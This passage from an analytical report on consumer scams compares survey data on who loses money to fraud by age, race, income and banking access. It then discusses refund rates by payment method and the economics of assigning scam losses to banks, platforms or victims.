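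The results on age also depend on what counts as fraud. Credit card fraud explains nearly all of the Federal Reserve's finding that older adults experience more fraud. In the Pew survey, younger people had lost money more often, even though they had had fewer years to lose it. One reason may be that older people spent much of their lives offline. Another is online shopping. Among adults under 30, 42% had received no refund for a purchase that was counterfeit or never arrived, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over.

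InvestmentNews' *Americans see fraud everywhere* describes another survey with a similar pattern. People aged 45 and under were more confident than older respondents that they could recognize digital fraud, but more of them had lost money to fraud (32% versus 20%).

In the AP-NORC poll, about seven in ten adults aged 60 and over received suspected scam attempts every day, compared with about four in ten of those under 30, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). More frequent contact with scammers therefore does not explain younger people's higher rates. Older adults may lose money in a smaller share of the attempts that reach them, which fits one of the FTC's explanations for its figures. They may also just be quicker to suspect that an unfamiliar message is a scam.

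The surveys have consistent findings on race. In the Pew survey, 29% of Black adults, 25% of Hispanic adults and 22% of Asian adults had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 18% of White adults.

The overall rates are much closer when failed attempts are excluded. In the Federal Reserve's survey, about 63% of the people who reported fraud that didn't involve a credit card had lost money, or about 5% of all adults. Bera estimates that unrefunded losses totaled $42.7 billion and averaged nearly $2,400. If that average covers everyone left with a loss, they numbered about 18 million, or 7% of adults. Gallup's rate is 6%, although only Gallup limited its question to scams.

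Definitions do not fully explain the differences between the surveys' figures. Pew's question covers hacking as well as scams, so its lifetime figure should be higher than Gallup's, but it was 21% against Gallup's 24%. AP-NORC's was lower still, at 17%. Some people who paid for a parcel that never came may say a scammer deceived them, but not that they "gave away" money. Others may have forgotten a small loss from years ago.

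The Crime Survey for England and Wales is only a limited check on these results. It defines fraud as deceiving someone for gain or causing a loss "or risk of loss", according to the UK government's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that offender and victim had no contact in 79% of incidents in the year to March 2025, so most of the fraud the survey measures is unlike the scam against Diane. The ONS analysis accounts for age, income, education, disability and several other characteristics together, which separates influences that simple comparisons mix. After this adjustment, disabled people had higher odds of being victims than non-disabled people.

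Separate British estimates from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, show that people over 50 fell victim to fraud somewhat less often than younger people in the year to March 2022, much as in the Pew survey. But the income pattern was different, with both lower and higher earners marginally more likely to be victims than middle earners. That could again come from mixing types of fraud, if card fraud affects the rich more and other fraud affects the poor more.

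### The same $500 in two households

Income affects the harm from a scam more than the chance of being scammed. Among Gallup's respondents in households earning less than $80,000, roughly the US median, 28% said the scam had caused severe financial hardship and 30% said moderate hardship. Together that is 58%, compared with 46% of all households that had lost money. One woman in her thirties lost all her household's money, several months' rent at $1,250 a month, to a fake rental listing.

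Suppose Rosa and Paul each send $500 to a fake online seller. Rosa has $400 in savings and Paul has $20,000. The loss takes 2.5% of Paul's savings and all of Rosa's, and she has to put $100 of her electricity bill on a credit card.

A month later, each of them needs a $1,200 car repair. Paul pays from his savings. Rosa borrows the full amount, which brings her debt to $1,300. Without the scam, she would have borrowed only $800. If she repays the extra $500 after a year at 25% interest, she pays another $125. Paul, whose savings earn 4%, loses $20 in interest. In total, the scam has cost Rosa $625 and Paul $520.

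The calculation assumes that Rosa can borrow. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 12% of adults said they could not pay an unexpected $400 bill by any means. If Rosa were one of them, she might have to leave the car unrepaired and lose wages because she could not get to work.

Many people have as little saved as Rosa. Gallup cites a 2024 Federal Reserve survey in which 31% of adults could cover no more than $500 from savings. In the 2025 survey, 30% said they could not cover a $500 expense from savings. Among adults with incomes under $50,000, the share was 61%, and 40% could not even cover $100. The median loss to fraud in that income group, excluding credit cards, was $400.

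Gottfried and colleagues found less hardship than Gallup. Of the people who had ever lost money to an online scam or attack, 30% said it had hurt their finances a great deal or a fair amount. But these respondents were often looking back over many years, and their losses included thefts by hackers.

Savings protect people only against losses that are small relative to those savings. Diane had far more money than Rosa, but she lost 90% of it to the fake trading site.

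### Matching the surveys with the complaints

Complaint records show older adults reporting losses less often than younger adults but losing more when they do. The surveys support both findings. None of the US surveys finds that older adults fall for scams much more often, and the Federal Reserve's figures show losses rising with age. They cover people who lost money to fraud without a credit card, before any refund:

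| Group | Median loss | One in ten lost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–44 | $400 | $3,000 |
| Aged 45–59 | $400 | $9,000 |
| Aged 60 and over | $800 | $15,000 |
| Income under $50,000 | $400 | $4,750 |
| Income $50,000–$99,999 | $400 | $7,000 |
| Income $100,000 or more | $600 | $11,500 |

The largest losses differ much more between groups than typical losses do. The median loss among older victims was twice that among victims under 45, but the 90th-percentile loss was five times as high. An agency that adds up dollars will therefore see a problem concentrated among older people, even though a count of victims would include people of every age.

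Income affects both how often people lose money to fraud and how much the loss hurts them, but the agencies' published figures show neither effect. Poorer victims may also have more reason not to report fraud. Bera found that among people who reported fraud to their bank or another company, 23% of those with incomes under $50,000 felt that the company blamed them, compared with 7% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

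However, hardship also leads some people to report. In the Pew survey, 42% of victims whose finances had suffered a great deal or a fair amount told law enforcement, compared with 16% of those whose finances had suffered little or not at all. The complaint records probably miss many poorer victims, but the surveys do not show what share.

Gallup and Pew both found that Black adults are victims more often than White adults. This likely explains the FTC's finding that heavily Black communities file more complaints per resident but often fewer per victim.

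Gallup's total is about four times the $15.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FTC's database in 2025, so about 23% of the money lost was reported. Similarly, Gallup's respondents said that 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more had been reported to a federal agency. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because only 59 respondents described a scam reported to a federal agency.

The FTC's upper estimate of older adults' losses in 2025, $119.5 billion, is much harder to reconcile with the survey because it exceeds the $114 billion at the top of Gallup's range for adults of all ages. A survey can miss some of the largest losses, and Gallup counted only one scam per household. But younger people also lose large sums, so the FTC's upper estimate is probably too high.

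Repeated surveys could show whether cheaper scams are reaching more people. The Federal Reserve found that 8% of adults experienced fraud that didn't involve a credit card in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Reported losses rose sharply, which fits larger losses per victim better than a large increase in victims. But rounding could hide an increase of half a percentage point, or about 1.3 million people. The 8% figure also combines scams with unauthorized fraud, so a rise in one could offset a fall in the other.

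### AI scams by income

None of these surveys shows whether scams that use AI fall more heavily on poorer people. Gallup asked victims about AI but published only the overall share, 12%. Gottfried and colleagues found that 68% of adults expected AI to make online scams and attacks more common. The survey in InvestmentNews measured people's confidence that they could spot AI voices and deepfake video calls. The Federal Reserve asked workers whether they used AI in their jobs but did not ask fraud victims about AI.

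Gallup's sample is also too small to compare income groups reliably. Fewer than 60 of the 472 respondents who described a scam said it involved AI. If the 472 were split evenly between lower and higher incomes, the share of scams involving AI would have to differ by about seven percentage points between the groups for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a three-point gap would take about 26,000 survey respondents, five times Gallup's full sample. A survey of that size would still miss any AI that victims didn't notice.

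## Financial-inclusion research: people with limited access to banking

Rosa and Paul both had bank accounts. A person without an account can't wire $18,000 to a shell company, as Diane did, but also has no bank to call when a payment goes wrong. Limited access to banking could therefore protect people from large losses but make small ones harder to recover.

### Who lacks a full bank account

The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, surveyed almost 30,000 households in June 2023. About 4.2% of households (5.6 million) were unbanked, meaning nobody in them had a checking or savings account. Another 14.2% (19 million) were underbanked: they had an account but had also used a service such as a nonbank money order, a check casher or a payday loan in the previous year.

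The Federal Reserve estimates that 6% of adults were unbanked in 2025. It counts adults as unbanked if neither they nor their partner has an account, even if they live with parents who have one. The FDIC does not count those adults as unbanked.

In the Federal Reserve survey, 21% of adults with family incomes below $25,000 were unbanked, compared with 1% of those with $100,000 or more. The rate was 13% for Black adults, 12% for Hispanic adults and 3% for White adults. The groups with higher unbanked rates are largely the same ones that lose money to scams more often, so if unbanked people turned out to have more losses, the lack of an account might not be the reason.

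Only 2% of people aged 60 and over were unbanked, compared with 12% of those under 30. The older group, which reports the largest fraud losses, is therefore also the most likely to have a bank account that scammers can drain.

The categories of banking access are crude, since a household that bought one money order last year counts as underbanked even if it pays for everything else by phone. Greene, Hayashi and colleagues argue in *Defining Households That Are Underserved in Digital Payment Services* that the usual definitions are not enough to identify households without digital ways to pay. For scams, whether a household can pay digitally matters more than whether it has a bank account, because a scammer in another country needs some way to collect the money.

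### What unbanked households pay with

The FDIC asked households which payment services they used:

| Service | Banked households | Unbanked households |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card from a major network | 79% | 10% |
| Payment app such as PayPal, Venmo or Cash App | 51% | 20% |
| Reloadable prepaid card | 5% | 22% |
| Nonbank money order | 7% | 26% |
| Nonbank check cashing | 2% | 18% |
| Nonbank money transfer | 6% | 14% |
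| Cryptocurrency | 5% | 1% |

Two-thirds of unbanked households used neither payment apps nor prepaid cards, a group the FDIC calls "cash only". Scammers can still ask these people to buy gift cards or mail cash, but have fewer ways to take their money remotely.

Unbanked households that use payment apps or prepaid cards may have more at stake in them than banked households do. Among households with payment apps, 41% of the unbanked used them to save or keep money safe, compared with 14% of the banked. Of the unbanked households with prepaid cards, 59% received income on them. If a scammer empties a payment app, a user with a savings account still has those savings, but a user whose wages arrive in the app may lose all their money.

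Underbanked households are easier for scammers to reach than unbanked ones. They have bank accounts, and 70% have a credit card. They are more likely than fully banked households to access their accounts mainly by phone, and slightly more likely to use cryptocurrency (6% compared with 5%). If cheap AI conversation makes small scams profitable, these 19 million households could be more exposed than the 5.6 million with no account.

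### Getting the money back

Gallup found that victims sent the money themselves in about half of scams. They used payment apps in 42% of those cases and credit or debit cards in 31%. The payment method affects the outcome, partly because US law and card-company rules protect some payments better than others.

Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) describes a survey of 4,682 US adults, 17% of whom had lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack, at least temporarily. The table combines its results with the Federal Reserve's figures on fraud, which cover the most recent case each person experienced and exclude credit cards:

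| Payment method | Victims who got money back (Consumer Reports) | People left with a loss (Federal Reserve) | Median loss before refunds | Median loss after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 61% | – | – | – |
| Debit card | 45% | 31% | $300 | $0 |
| Check | 43% | – | – | – |
| Bank transfer | 37% | nearly 40% | $2,000 | $100 |
| Digital wallet | 32% | – | – | – |
| Cash | 32% | – | – | – |
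| Prepaid or gift card | 19% | – | – | – |
| Payment app | 15% | 52% | $500 | $200 |
| Government benefit card (EBT) | 13% | – | – | – |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% | 65% | $1,200 | $900 |

The two percentage columns do not add up to 100% because the Federal Reserve also counts people targeted by fraud who lost no money. Still, in both surveys debit cards rank well above payment apps, and cryptocurrency ranks last.

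About 800 people in the Consumer Reports survey had lost money, and they are divided among ten payment methods and two other categories. The percentages for cash and benefit cards may be based on very few people, so the table is poor evidence that cash is safer than an app.

If 100 people each lose $500 to fraud when paying by credit card, and 61 get all of it back, the group loses $19,500. If they use payment apps instead and only 15 are repaid, the group loses $42,500. Most unbanked people can't choose to pay by credit card, because only one unbanked household in ten has one.

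But cards may protect people less against scams than the table suggests. Gallup found that victims recovered nothing in 66% of scams, and that the pattern was broadly similar for payment apps and cards. Its survey mostly covers scams, whereas the other two also include thefts in which nobody was deceived. Those thefts are easier to reverse, which could explain much of the advantage of cards. Gallup also combined credit and debit cards, which could hide a difference between them.

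Having a bank may also help scam victims recover their money. According to PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026), an article from a payments news site, the recovery rate was 22 percentage points higher for people who reported to a bank than for those who reported elsewhere. Reporting to a bank may not have caused the difference, since people who paid by card are more likely both to call a bank and to have a payment that can be reversed.

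Differences in payment methods may also contribute to racial gaps. ASIS (2025), an association of security professionals, cites research showing that complaints from US communities of color more often involved debit cards, cash, cryptocurrency and money orders, while White Americans more often used credit cards. In the Consumer Reports survey, 29% of Black victims recovered money, compared with 46% of Hispanic victims. The difference between Black and White victims was not statistically significant after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics.

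Scammers increasingly prefer payment methods with weaker protection. Hayashi and Toh (2025), in *Contact and Payment Methods Used for the Top Five Categories of Scams*, found growing use of cryptocurrency, payment apps and bank transfers in all five categories.

### An account with little money in it

People with bank accounts still differ in how large a financial shock they can absorb. Routh and Toh (2025), in *How Do Consumers' Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?*, used the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey to compare people on this measure. They called people financially vulnerable if they could not cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, and financially resilient if they could also cover three months' expenses after losing their income. About 29% of adults were vulnerable, 51% were resilient, and the rest were in between.

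Among people whose latest fraud involved a bank account product, such as a debit card or a transfer, 39% of the vulnerable were left with a loss, compared with 20% of the resilient. Vulnerable victims were both more likely to lose money in the first place (78% compared with 63%) and, if they did, less likely to get all of it back (about half compared with more than two-thirds).

The failure to recover money matters more. If vulnerable people had recovered their losses at the resilient group's rate, about 25% would have been left with a loss instead of 39%, which would close roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two groups.

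People in the vulnerable group also spent more time trying to recover their money and got worse results. About 22% of them spent 40 hours or more, twice the share in the resilient group. At $15 an hour, 40 hours of work would pay $600, more than the median fraud loss of $500.

Routh and Toh suggest several explanations. Vulnerable people may experience more scams in which they make the payment themselves, and banks usually don't have to refund those payments. They may also know less about how to claim, or banks may treat customers with small balances less favorably. The survey cannot separate these causes. Faster complaint handling would do little for poorer victims if the main reason is the type of fraud, but it could help a great deal if the problem is how banks treat them.

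These results are weak evidence about people without bank accounts, because even if every unbanked adult were financially vulnerable, about four in five vulnerable people would still have an account.

### The missing comparison

None of these figures shows whether unbanked people lose more to scams than banked people. The Federal Reserve asks the same respondents about bank accounts and fraud, but its report breaks down fraud only by income and age. Gallup doesn't report losses by banking status either. Routh and Toh separate fraud involving bank products from fraud involving other products, but this doesn't show which victims are unbanked, because a person with a bank account can also lose money on a prepaid card.

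The Federal Reserve could publish a rough comparison of the fraud rate among unbanked people with the overall rate of 8%. If 6% of its 12,934 respondents were unbanked, the sample would include about 780 unbanked people. With a fraud rate of around 10% in that group, the margin of error would be at least two percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a large difference. Fewer than 100 of the group would be victims, too few to compare losses by payment method.

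Such a comparison would also miss many people who live on cash, because the survey is online. Estimates of cryptocurrency use show how much this could matter. The Federal Reserve found that 6% of unbanked adults had used cryptocurrency for payments or transfers in 2025, while the FDIC found that only 1% of unbanked households had used it for anything in the year before its 2023 survey. The different years may explain some of the gap, but the Federal Reserve warns that its respondents may be more connected to technology than the population as a whole. Unbanked people who answer online surveys are probably also easier for scammers to reach than those who don't.

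The FDIC revised its household survey for a 2025 round. In a survey the size of the 2023 one, a question about fraud would reach roughly 1,250 unbanked households, including many that pay only in cash.

### Mobile money and new languages

American figures are a poor guide to countries where people without bank accounts use mobile money, which lets them store and send money through a phone company or similar firm and withdraw cash at a local shop or kiosk. Most unbanked households in the United States are hard to rob remotely because they use cash. Being unbanked offers much less protection to mobile-money users, who can send a payment to a scammer within seconds.

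AI could increase the danger by making scams profitable in more languages. Suppose a scammer can reach 20,000 speakers of a small language, and one in 1,000 pays $200. The 20 victims bring in $4,000. At four cents per target and $50 to move each payment, the scam costs $1,800, leaving a profit of $2,200. The scam would lose money if the scammer also had to spend $5,000 recruiting and training speakers. A model that already writes the language well removes that expense, so the scam becomes profitable even though the victims are no richer or more trusting.

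Synthetic voices could extend this fraud to people who read little or speak a language they seldom write. But AI models tend to work less well in languages with little text or recorded speech to learn from, and a clumsy message may put people on their guard.

Scammers already use AI to work across languages, but the cases that OpenAI and Gressel et al. described involve widely spoken languages that scammers had reason to learn or hire speakers of even without AI. These cases don't show scammers entering small language communities they used to skip, so that part of the argument is still a prediction.

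A mobile-money company could test whether fraud increases when AI models become fluent in its customers' languages. It could compare fraud reports from speakers of each language before and after that point. If fluency does increase fraud, reports should rise soon after models become fluent in each language, rather than at the same time everywhere.

### Giving up digital payments

Scams can harm people beyond the money they lose. In PYMNTS's *Financial Scams and Consumer Trust* (2025), over half of victims said they had cut back on online shopping and social activity, and 42% were considering a new bank. Fewer people seem to switch. The Federal Reserve found that 12% of people who experienced fraud that didn't involve a credit card had changed their bank or another financial company.

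A woman in her fifties told Gallup that after a fake social media advert cheated her, she looked elsewhere for the necklace and earrings she wanted to give her daughter. She found them on Etsy, an online marketplace, but was too afraid to buy them. No total of fraud losses includes her or the honest seller.

Giving up a bank account after fraud costs more for people who have no cheap alternative. Suppose Rosa stops using hers after losing $500 to a scam. Each month she pays 2% to cash $1,600 of paychecks and buys three money orders at $2 each to pay her bills. At these invented prices, she spends $38 a month, or $456 a year, almost as much as she lost to the scam.

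Refunds may prevent some loss of trust in banks. PYMNTS found that 70% of victims who recovered nothing trusted their bank or credit union, compared with 90% of those who recovered most or all of their money. Victims who already trusted their bank may have been more willing to ask it for help, so the refunds may not explain the whole difference.

Some people avoid banks without having been victims of fraud. In the FDIC survey, 16% of unbanked households gave distrust of banks as their main reason for having no account. Only not having enough money for a minimum balance was a more common main reason. PCBB's *The Unbanked* (2026), a newsletter for bankers, describes Federal Reserve focus groups in which people mentioned both fees and the fear of hacks. If news about AI scams adds to that fear, it could keep people using cash, which makes them harder to scam remotely but leaves them paying more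 for ordinary services.

### Closed accounts and rejected customers

Scammers can also use a victim's account to receive other people's money. Typically, they offer the victim a fake job that involves accepting payments and passing them on. The account holder may believe the work is real, but the transactions look like a money mule's to the bank, which may close the account.

A woman in her twenties told Gallup that she had received a fake job offer in the post, to work as a secret shopper. She lost money, but feared the police would charge her for her part in the scheme. People in her position have a strong reason not to report the fraud.

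A closed account can make it harder to open another, because banks often check an applicant's history. About 12% of unbanked households told the FDIC that past banking or credit problems were one reason they had no account. Unpaid overdrafts and old debts could explain many of these cases, so the figure doesn't measure how many scam victims banks have shut out.

If criminals can open accounts with deepfakes, banks have more reason to demand proof of identity, and stricter checks could exclude some legitimate applicants. According to the FDIC, 16% of unbanked households that wanted an account said they lacked the identification to open one. Having to provide a second document or complete a video check would be a minor nuisance for many customers but could prevent these households from opening an account.

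Checks on payments raise a similar problem. A bank can compare an established customer's latest transfer with years of earlier ones, but it has little history for someone who opened an account last week. Suppose it screens 10,000 payments from established customers and 10,000 from new ones, with ten scams in each group. If it wrongly blocks 1% of honest payments from established customers and 5% of those from new ones, it stops about 100 honest payments in the first group and 500 in the second, even though the scam rate is the same.

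These numbers are invented, and the FDIC's figures do not show how rejection rates from fraud checks vary with income or length of time with the bank. Banks could publish those rates without revealing how their checks work. Researchers could then see whether protecting Diane's savings is making it harder for Rosa to pay her rent.

### Compensation for small losses

India's scheme to compensate victims of small digital frauds addresses the losses that matter most to people like Rosa. American data can give a rough idea of what a similar rule would do with a hypothetical limit of $500 per victim.

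If each of the 15.1 million victims in Gallup's estimate claimed once under a small-loss rule, the payments would total at most about $7.6 billion, or 11% of the money lost. Yet roughly half of the victims would get all their money back, because the median loss was $500.

It would cover a larger share of losses for poorer victims than for richer or older ones. Based on the Federal Reserve's median losses, more than half of victims with incomes under $50,000 would recover everything, but fewer than half of those aged 60 and over would. Diane would receive $500 of the $27,900 she lost, less than 2%.

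Small claims are expensive to check relative to their size. If investigating a $90 loss costs a bank $40, the bank may save money by paying without an investigation, but that would invite false claims. Requiring strict evidence would discourage real claims, because people who lost $90 may not think it worth the effort. The total cost could also rise if AI makes small scams more common.

Eligibility matters as much as the limit. If the scheme covers only unauthorized payments, it will exclude people whom a scammer persuaded to send the money themselves. If it works only through banks, it will exclude people who lost money from a nonbank payment app or prepaid card, including many of the unbanked victims with the least money to spare.

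## Theory: where the law should place a scam loss

The scammer ought to pay for the refunds that Rosa and Diane would receive, but Diane doesn't know Daniel's real name, and her money is probably in another country. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) argued that lawsuits are a weaker way to control risk when the person who did the harm may be unable to pay or may never be sued. Both are usually true of scammers. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether the victim, the banks, the platform, the telecom company or the developer bears the loss. If they do nothing, it stays with the victim.

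### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents, including the losses themselves, prevention, and settling claims. This suggests placing a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost. That party need not be the richest or the most blameworthy.

American judges often use a formula called the Learned Hand test to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the test, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss from going without it. If a payment has a 1% chance of leading to a $1,000 loss, the expected loss is $10, so a bank was negligent if it could have prevented the loss with a $2 check but didn't run one.

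A court needs to know all those numbers to apply the test. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that the court ask only which party can best compare the costs and act on the result, and leave the loss with that party. That party then has a strong reason to work out whether the $2 check is worthwhile.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for a loss only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that both rules can make a company take the right amount of care, but that they have different effects on how much of a risky activity it carries out. In Shavell's model:

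social value = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Here x is the company's level of care and y is how much of the activity it does. The company's own benefit, after paying for its care, is a(x, y), and l(x) is the expected loss to others from each unit of activity. A strictly liable company pays y × l(x), so it earns most by doing what is best for society. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard pays nothing for losses, so it can ignore y × l(x).

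Suppose a social network earns $5 from an advert that causes $8 in expected scam losses even after proper checks. Under a negligence rule, the network runs the advert, because it owes nothing once it has made those checks. Under strict liability it refuses the advert, because it would expect to pay $8 to earn $5.

The same problem affects anything else the legal standard leaves out. Shavell's example is research into safety technology. If the law required banks only to check the payee's name and show a warning, a bank that did both would have little financial reason to develop better ways of spotting scams. That matters when scammers' methods are changing quickly.

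Liability would be unnecessary if customers knew how risky each company was, because careless companies would lose business. But if diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, a restaurant gains nothing by being cleaner than its competitors. Bank customers seem to be in a similar position. Since 2023, Britain's payments regulator has published the scam records of the largest banking groups. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that this probably had little effect on which bank people chose.

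Victims' behavior can also affect the risk. Shavell proved that when the two sides are strangers, no liability rule can give both the right incentives, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose behavior matters more, or add another tool such as a tax.

Shavell deliberately left out fairness, the cost of running the legal system and people's dislike of risk. In his model, taking $500 from Rosa does as much harm as taking it from Paul.

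### Ten scams and three ways to stop them

Suppose ten scams of $1,000 each begin with adverts on one social network and end with payments from one bank. Three measures could stop some of them:

| Measure | Who pays for it | Cost | Scams stopped | Cost per scam stopped | Losses prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert checks | Platform | $1,000 | 5 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Payment delays | Bank | $2,000 | 4 | $500 | $2,000 |
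| Extra vigilance | Customers | $6,000 | 3 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |

Advert checks and payment delays are each worthwhile on their own, because each stops a $1,000 loss for less than $1,000. Extra vigilance is not worthwhile, because customers would spend $6,000 worth of time, mostly checking honest payments, to save $3,000.

The platform is the least-cost avoider, but making it the only liable party would waste what the bank can do. If the checks and the delays stop different scams, together they stop nine of the ten:

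| Who is liable | Measures taken | Scams that succeed | Prevention costs plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so victims bear the loss | None | 10 | $10,000 |
| Bank only | Payment delays | 6 | $8,000 |
| Platform only | Advert checks | 5 | $6,000 |
| Bank, which can recover from a platform that skipped the checks | Both | 1 | $4,000 |

When only the bank is liable, it introduces delays because they cut its costs from $10,000 to $8,000. The platform owes nothing, so it saves $1,000 by not checking adverts. The bank could offer to pay for the checks, which would save it $5,000. In practice there are many banks and platforms, and each bank would prefer the others to pay.

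Now suppose the bank refunds the victims and can then reclaim the full amount from a platform that failed to check its adverts. Skipping the checks would cost the platform $6,000 even if the bank delayed payments, so the platform spends the $1,000 on checks. The bank must cover the five scams that remain, and delaying payments reduces its costs from $5,000 to $3,000. Victims deal only with their bank and do not have to prove which company failed.

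Splitting every loss equally works less well. The platform still checks adverts, but the bank saves only $500 for each scam it stops. Its delays prevent $4,000 in losses and save it $2,000, exactly what they cost. If the delays cost slightly more, the bank would drop them even though society would still benefit from them.

The best combination also depends on how far the measures overlap. If the bank's delays stopped only scams that the platform's advert checks already caught, the $2,000 spent on the delays would be wasted. If they stopped 40% of the scams that got past the checks, they would stop two more and just break even. A regulator therefore needs to know how many additional scams each measure stops when the others are already in place. An AI developer's measures might stop few additional scams, because a scammer whom one model refuses can switch to another.

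Scams start on different companies' services. Frontier Economics cites figures from the British regulator showing that 69% of fraud cases but 30% of the money lost originated on online platforms, while calls and texts accounted for 12% of cases and 31% of the money. Arnal (2025) argues in *How to ensure a safer future for retail payments* that the mismatch between where fraud happens and who is liable for it is becoming unsustainable in the European Union.

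### What a liable platform would do

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects users with both safe and harmful firms. The platform would not need to be liable if harmful firms could pay for all the damage they caused. When they can't, making the platform liable for the rest gives it a reason to charge firms more and to spend more on finding and blocking the harmful ones. In examples that Spier (2023) presented at an FTC conference, the platform bears 75% of the loss when harmful firms can pay some of it and 100% when they can pay nothing, which is close to the situation with scammers.

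Higher advertising prices alone would not keep scammers out. In Spier's basic model, harmful firms gain more than safe ones from each interaction. If harmful firms also never pay for the harm they cause, a price rise drives away safe firms first, so the platform has to rely on detection.

*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third‐Party Goods?* is less favorable to platform liability. In its model, liability is less likely to benefit consumers when sellers cannot pay for the harm they cause, and more likely when platforms face competition. But liability harms consumers in the model partly by reducing sellers' investment in safety, and scammers make no such investment. Weak competition is a stronger objection to liability, because a few companies carry much of the world's social media advertising.

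### Careless customers and false claims

Moral hazard means that people take less care when they know someone else will cover the loss. PYMNTS warned in *Liability Remains Murky Despite Reduction in UK Push Payments Fraud Fine* that Britain's refund rule might make people think less carefully about whom they pay.

Suppose phoning a seller before paying takes $5 worth of a customer's time and reduces the chance of a $1,000 loss from 2% to 1%. Without refunds, the call saves the customer $10 on average, so it is worth making. If the bank refunds the full loss, only the bank gains from the call. Making customers bear the first $100 of a loss would hardly help, because the call would then save them just $1 on average.

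This reasoning applies best to people who already have doubts, such as someone tempted by a suspiciously cheap laptop. Diane thought she was investing with a friend's help, so she had no reason to wonder who would cover a scam loss. Victims who get a refund also still feel shame and have to wait for their money.

The law can refuse refunds to the most careless customers. Braithwaite, in *Gross negligence in bank payments law*, finds that this exception is in practice the most relevant limit on a British bank's duty to refund, but calls gross negligence a "slippery concept". Because the standard is vague, one bank may refund a customer whom another would refuse.

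The British regulator saw no sign that customers became significantly less cautious in the first 18 months of its refund rule (PSR, 2026). This is weak evidence against moral hazard, because only 24% of consumers in an early survey knew the rule existed.

A bank can also help its customers be careful, so it may be the least-cost avoider even of mistakes they make. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, asked about 9,000 British adults to consider three payments, one of them fraudulent, in a mock banking app. Messages about the money they could lose and about what other people do made volunteers 18% less likely to fall for the fraud, and the effect faded with repetition. An app that saved its warnings for risky payments and had prominent buttons for canceling or postponing made them 81% less likely to fall for it. No scammer was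 on the phone urging the volunteers to ignore the screen, so the effect could be smaller in real life.

Refunds could also attract false claims. A customer could send $1,000 to an accomplice, report a scam and share the refund. But the accomplice needs an account in somebody's name, and a receiving bank that must pay part of the refund has good reason to investigate that account. British firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false, though a few told Frontier Economics that they suspected more false claims than they could prove.

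### The cash-machine case

Banks can become careless too if customers bear the losses. The classic example is in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, where the security researcher Ross Anderson compared American and British rules on disputed cash-machine withdrawals in the early 1990s. In the United States, a court had accepted a customer's word over the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them.

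Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals and found that most frauds exploited blunders and bad management and involved little sophisticated code-breaking. Britain's rules made such failures more likely. Dishonest staff could steal from accounts knowing the bank would probably blame the customer, and banks that turned away complaints kept no central records that might have revealed a pattern. In the United States, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

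American banks also spent less on security than British ones, although they bore more of the losses. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* that this had puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, meaning that British banks grew careless because the law shielded them. Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *Information Security Economics* that British banks also suffered more fraud, but said only that moral hazard "may have been" the cause. If they were right, liability made banks spend their security budgets more effectively.

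The comparison covers only two countries, whose banks differed in many other ways. Customers suing British banks had also hired Anderson as an expert. And the comparison concerns unauthorized fraud, where the banks controlled the machines, the cards and the PINs and so could prevent most of the losses, whereas Diane's bank saw only the last stage of her scam. False claims may also be a bigger problem with scams, because a camera can show who took cash from a machine but not whether a customer believed a lie.

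### Passing the cost to other customers

In Shavell's model of a competitive market, companies pass the whole cost of liability on to customers, because prices equal the cost of production plus expected payments to victims. Who pays can also depend on how a company sets its prices. In *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, Creti and Verdier (2011) found that fraud liability changes what a monopoly payment platform charges consumers and merchants.

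Liability may not change a company's behavior if the company can pass the cost on through higher prices. In one version of the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making an AI provider liable for accidents raises the fees it charges other companies but leaves everyone's profits and investment in safety unchanged.

Even then, pass-through can help victims by turning a large loss into a small fee. Suppose ten of a bank's 1,000 customers lose $1,000 each and have to borrow the money for a year at 25% interest. Together the scams cost them $12,500. If the bank refunds them at once and charges every customer $10, the total cost is $10,000 and nobody has to borrow.

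A flat fee can also take money from poorer customers to refund richer ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 customers are poor and half are rich. Ten poor customers lose $400 each and ten rich ones lose $2,000 each, for a total of $24,000. A $24 fee covers the refunds, but the poor customers together pay $12,000 and get $4,000 back. The ten poor victims are better off, while the other 490 poor customers each pay $24 and get nothing back. Losses in the Federal Reserve's survey also rise with income, though less steeply than in this example.

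Limiting refunds to $500 per victim would cut the fee to $9. Poor customers would then pay $4,500 and get $4,000 back, while each rich victim would still lose $1,500. Charging in proportion to the amounts people transfer would also protect poorer customers, without reducing refunds. British firms may not have passed much of the cost on to customers so far. Frontier Economics found that most seemed able to absorb it in the first year.

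### Customers a bank would rather not have

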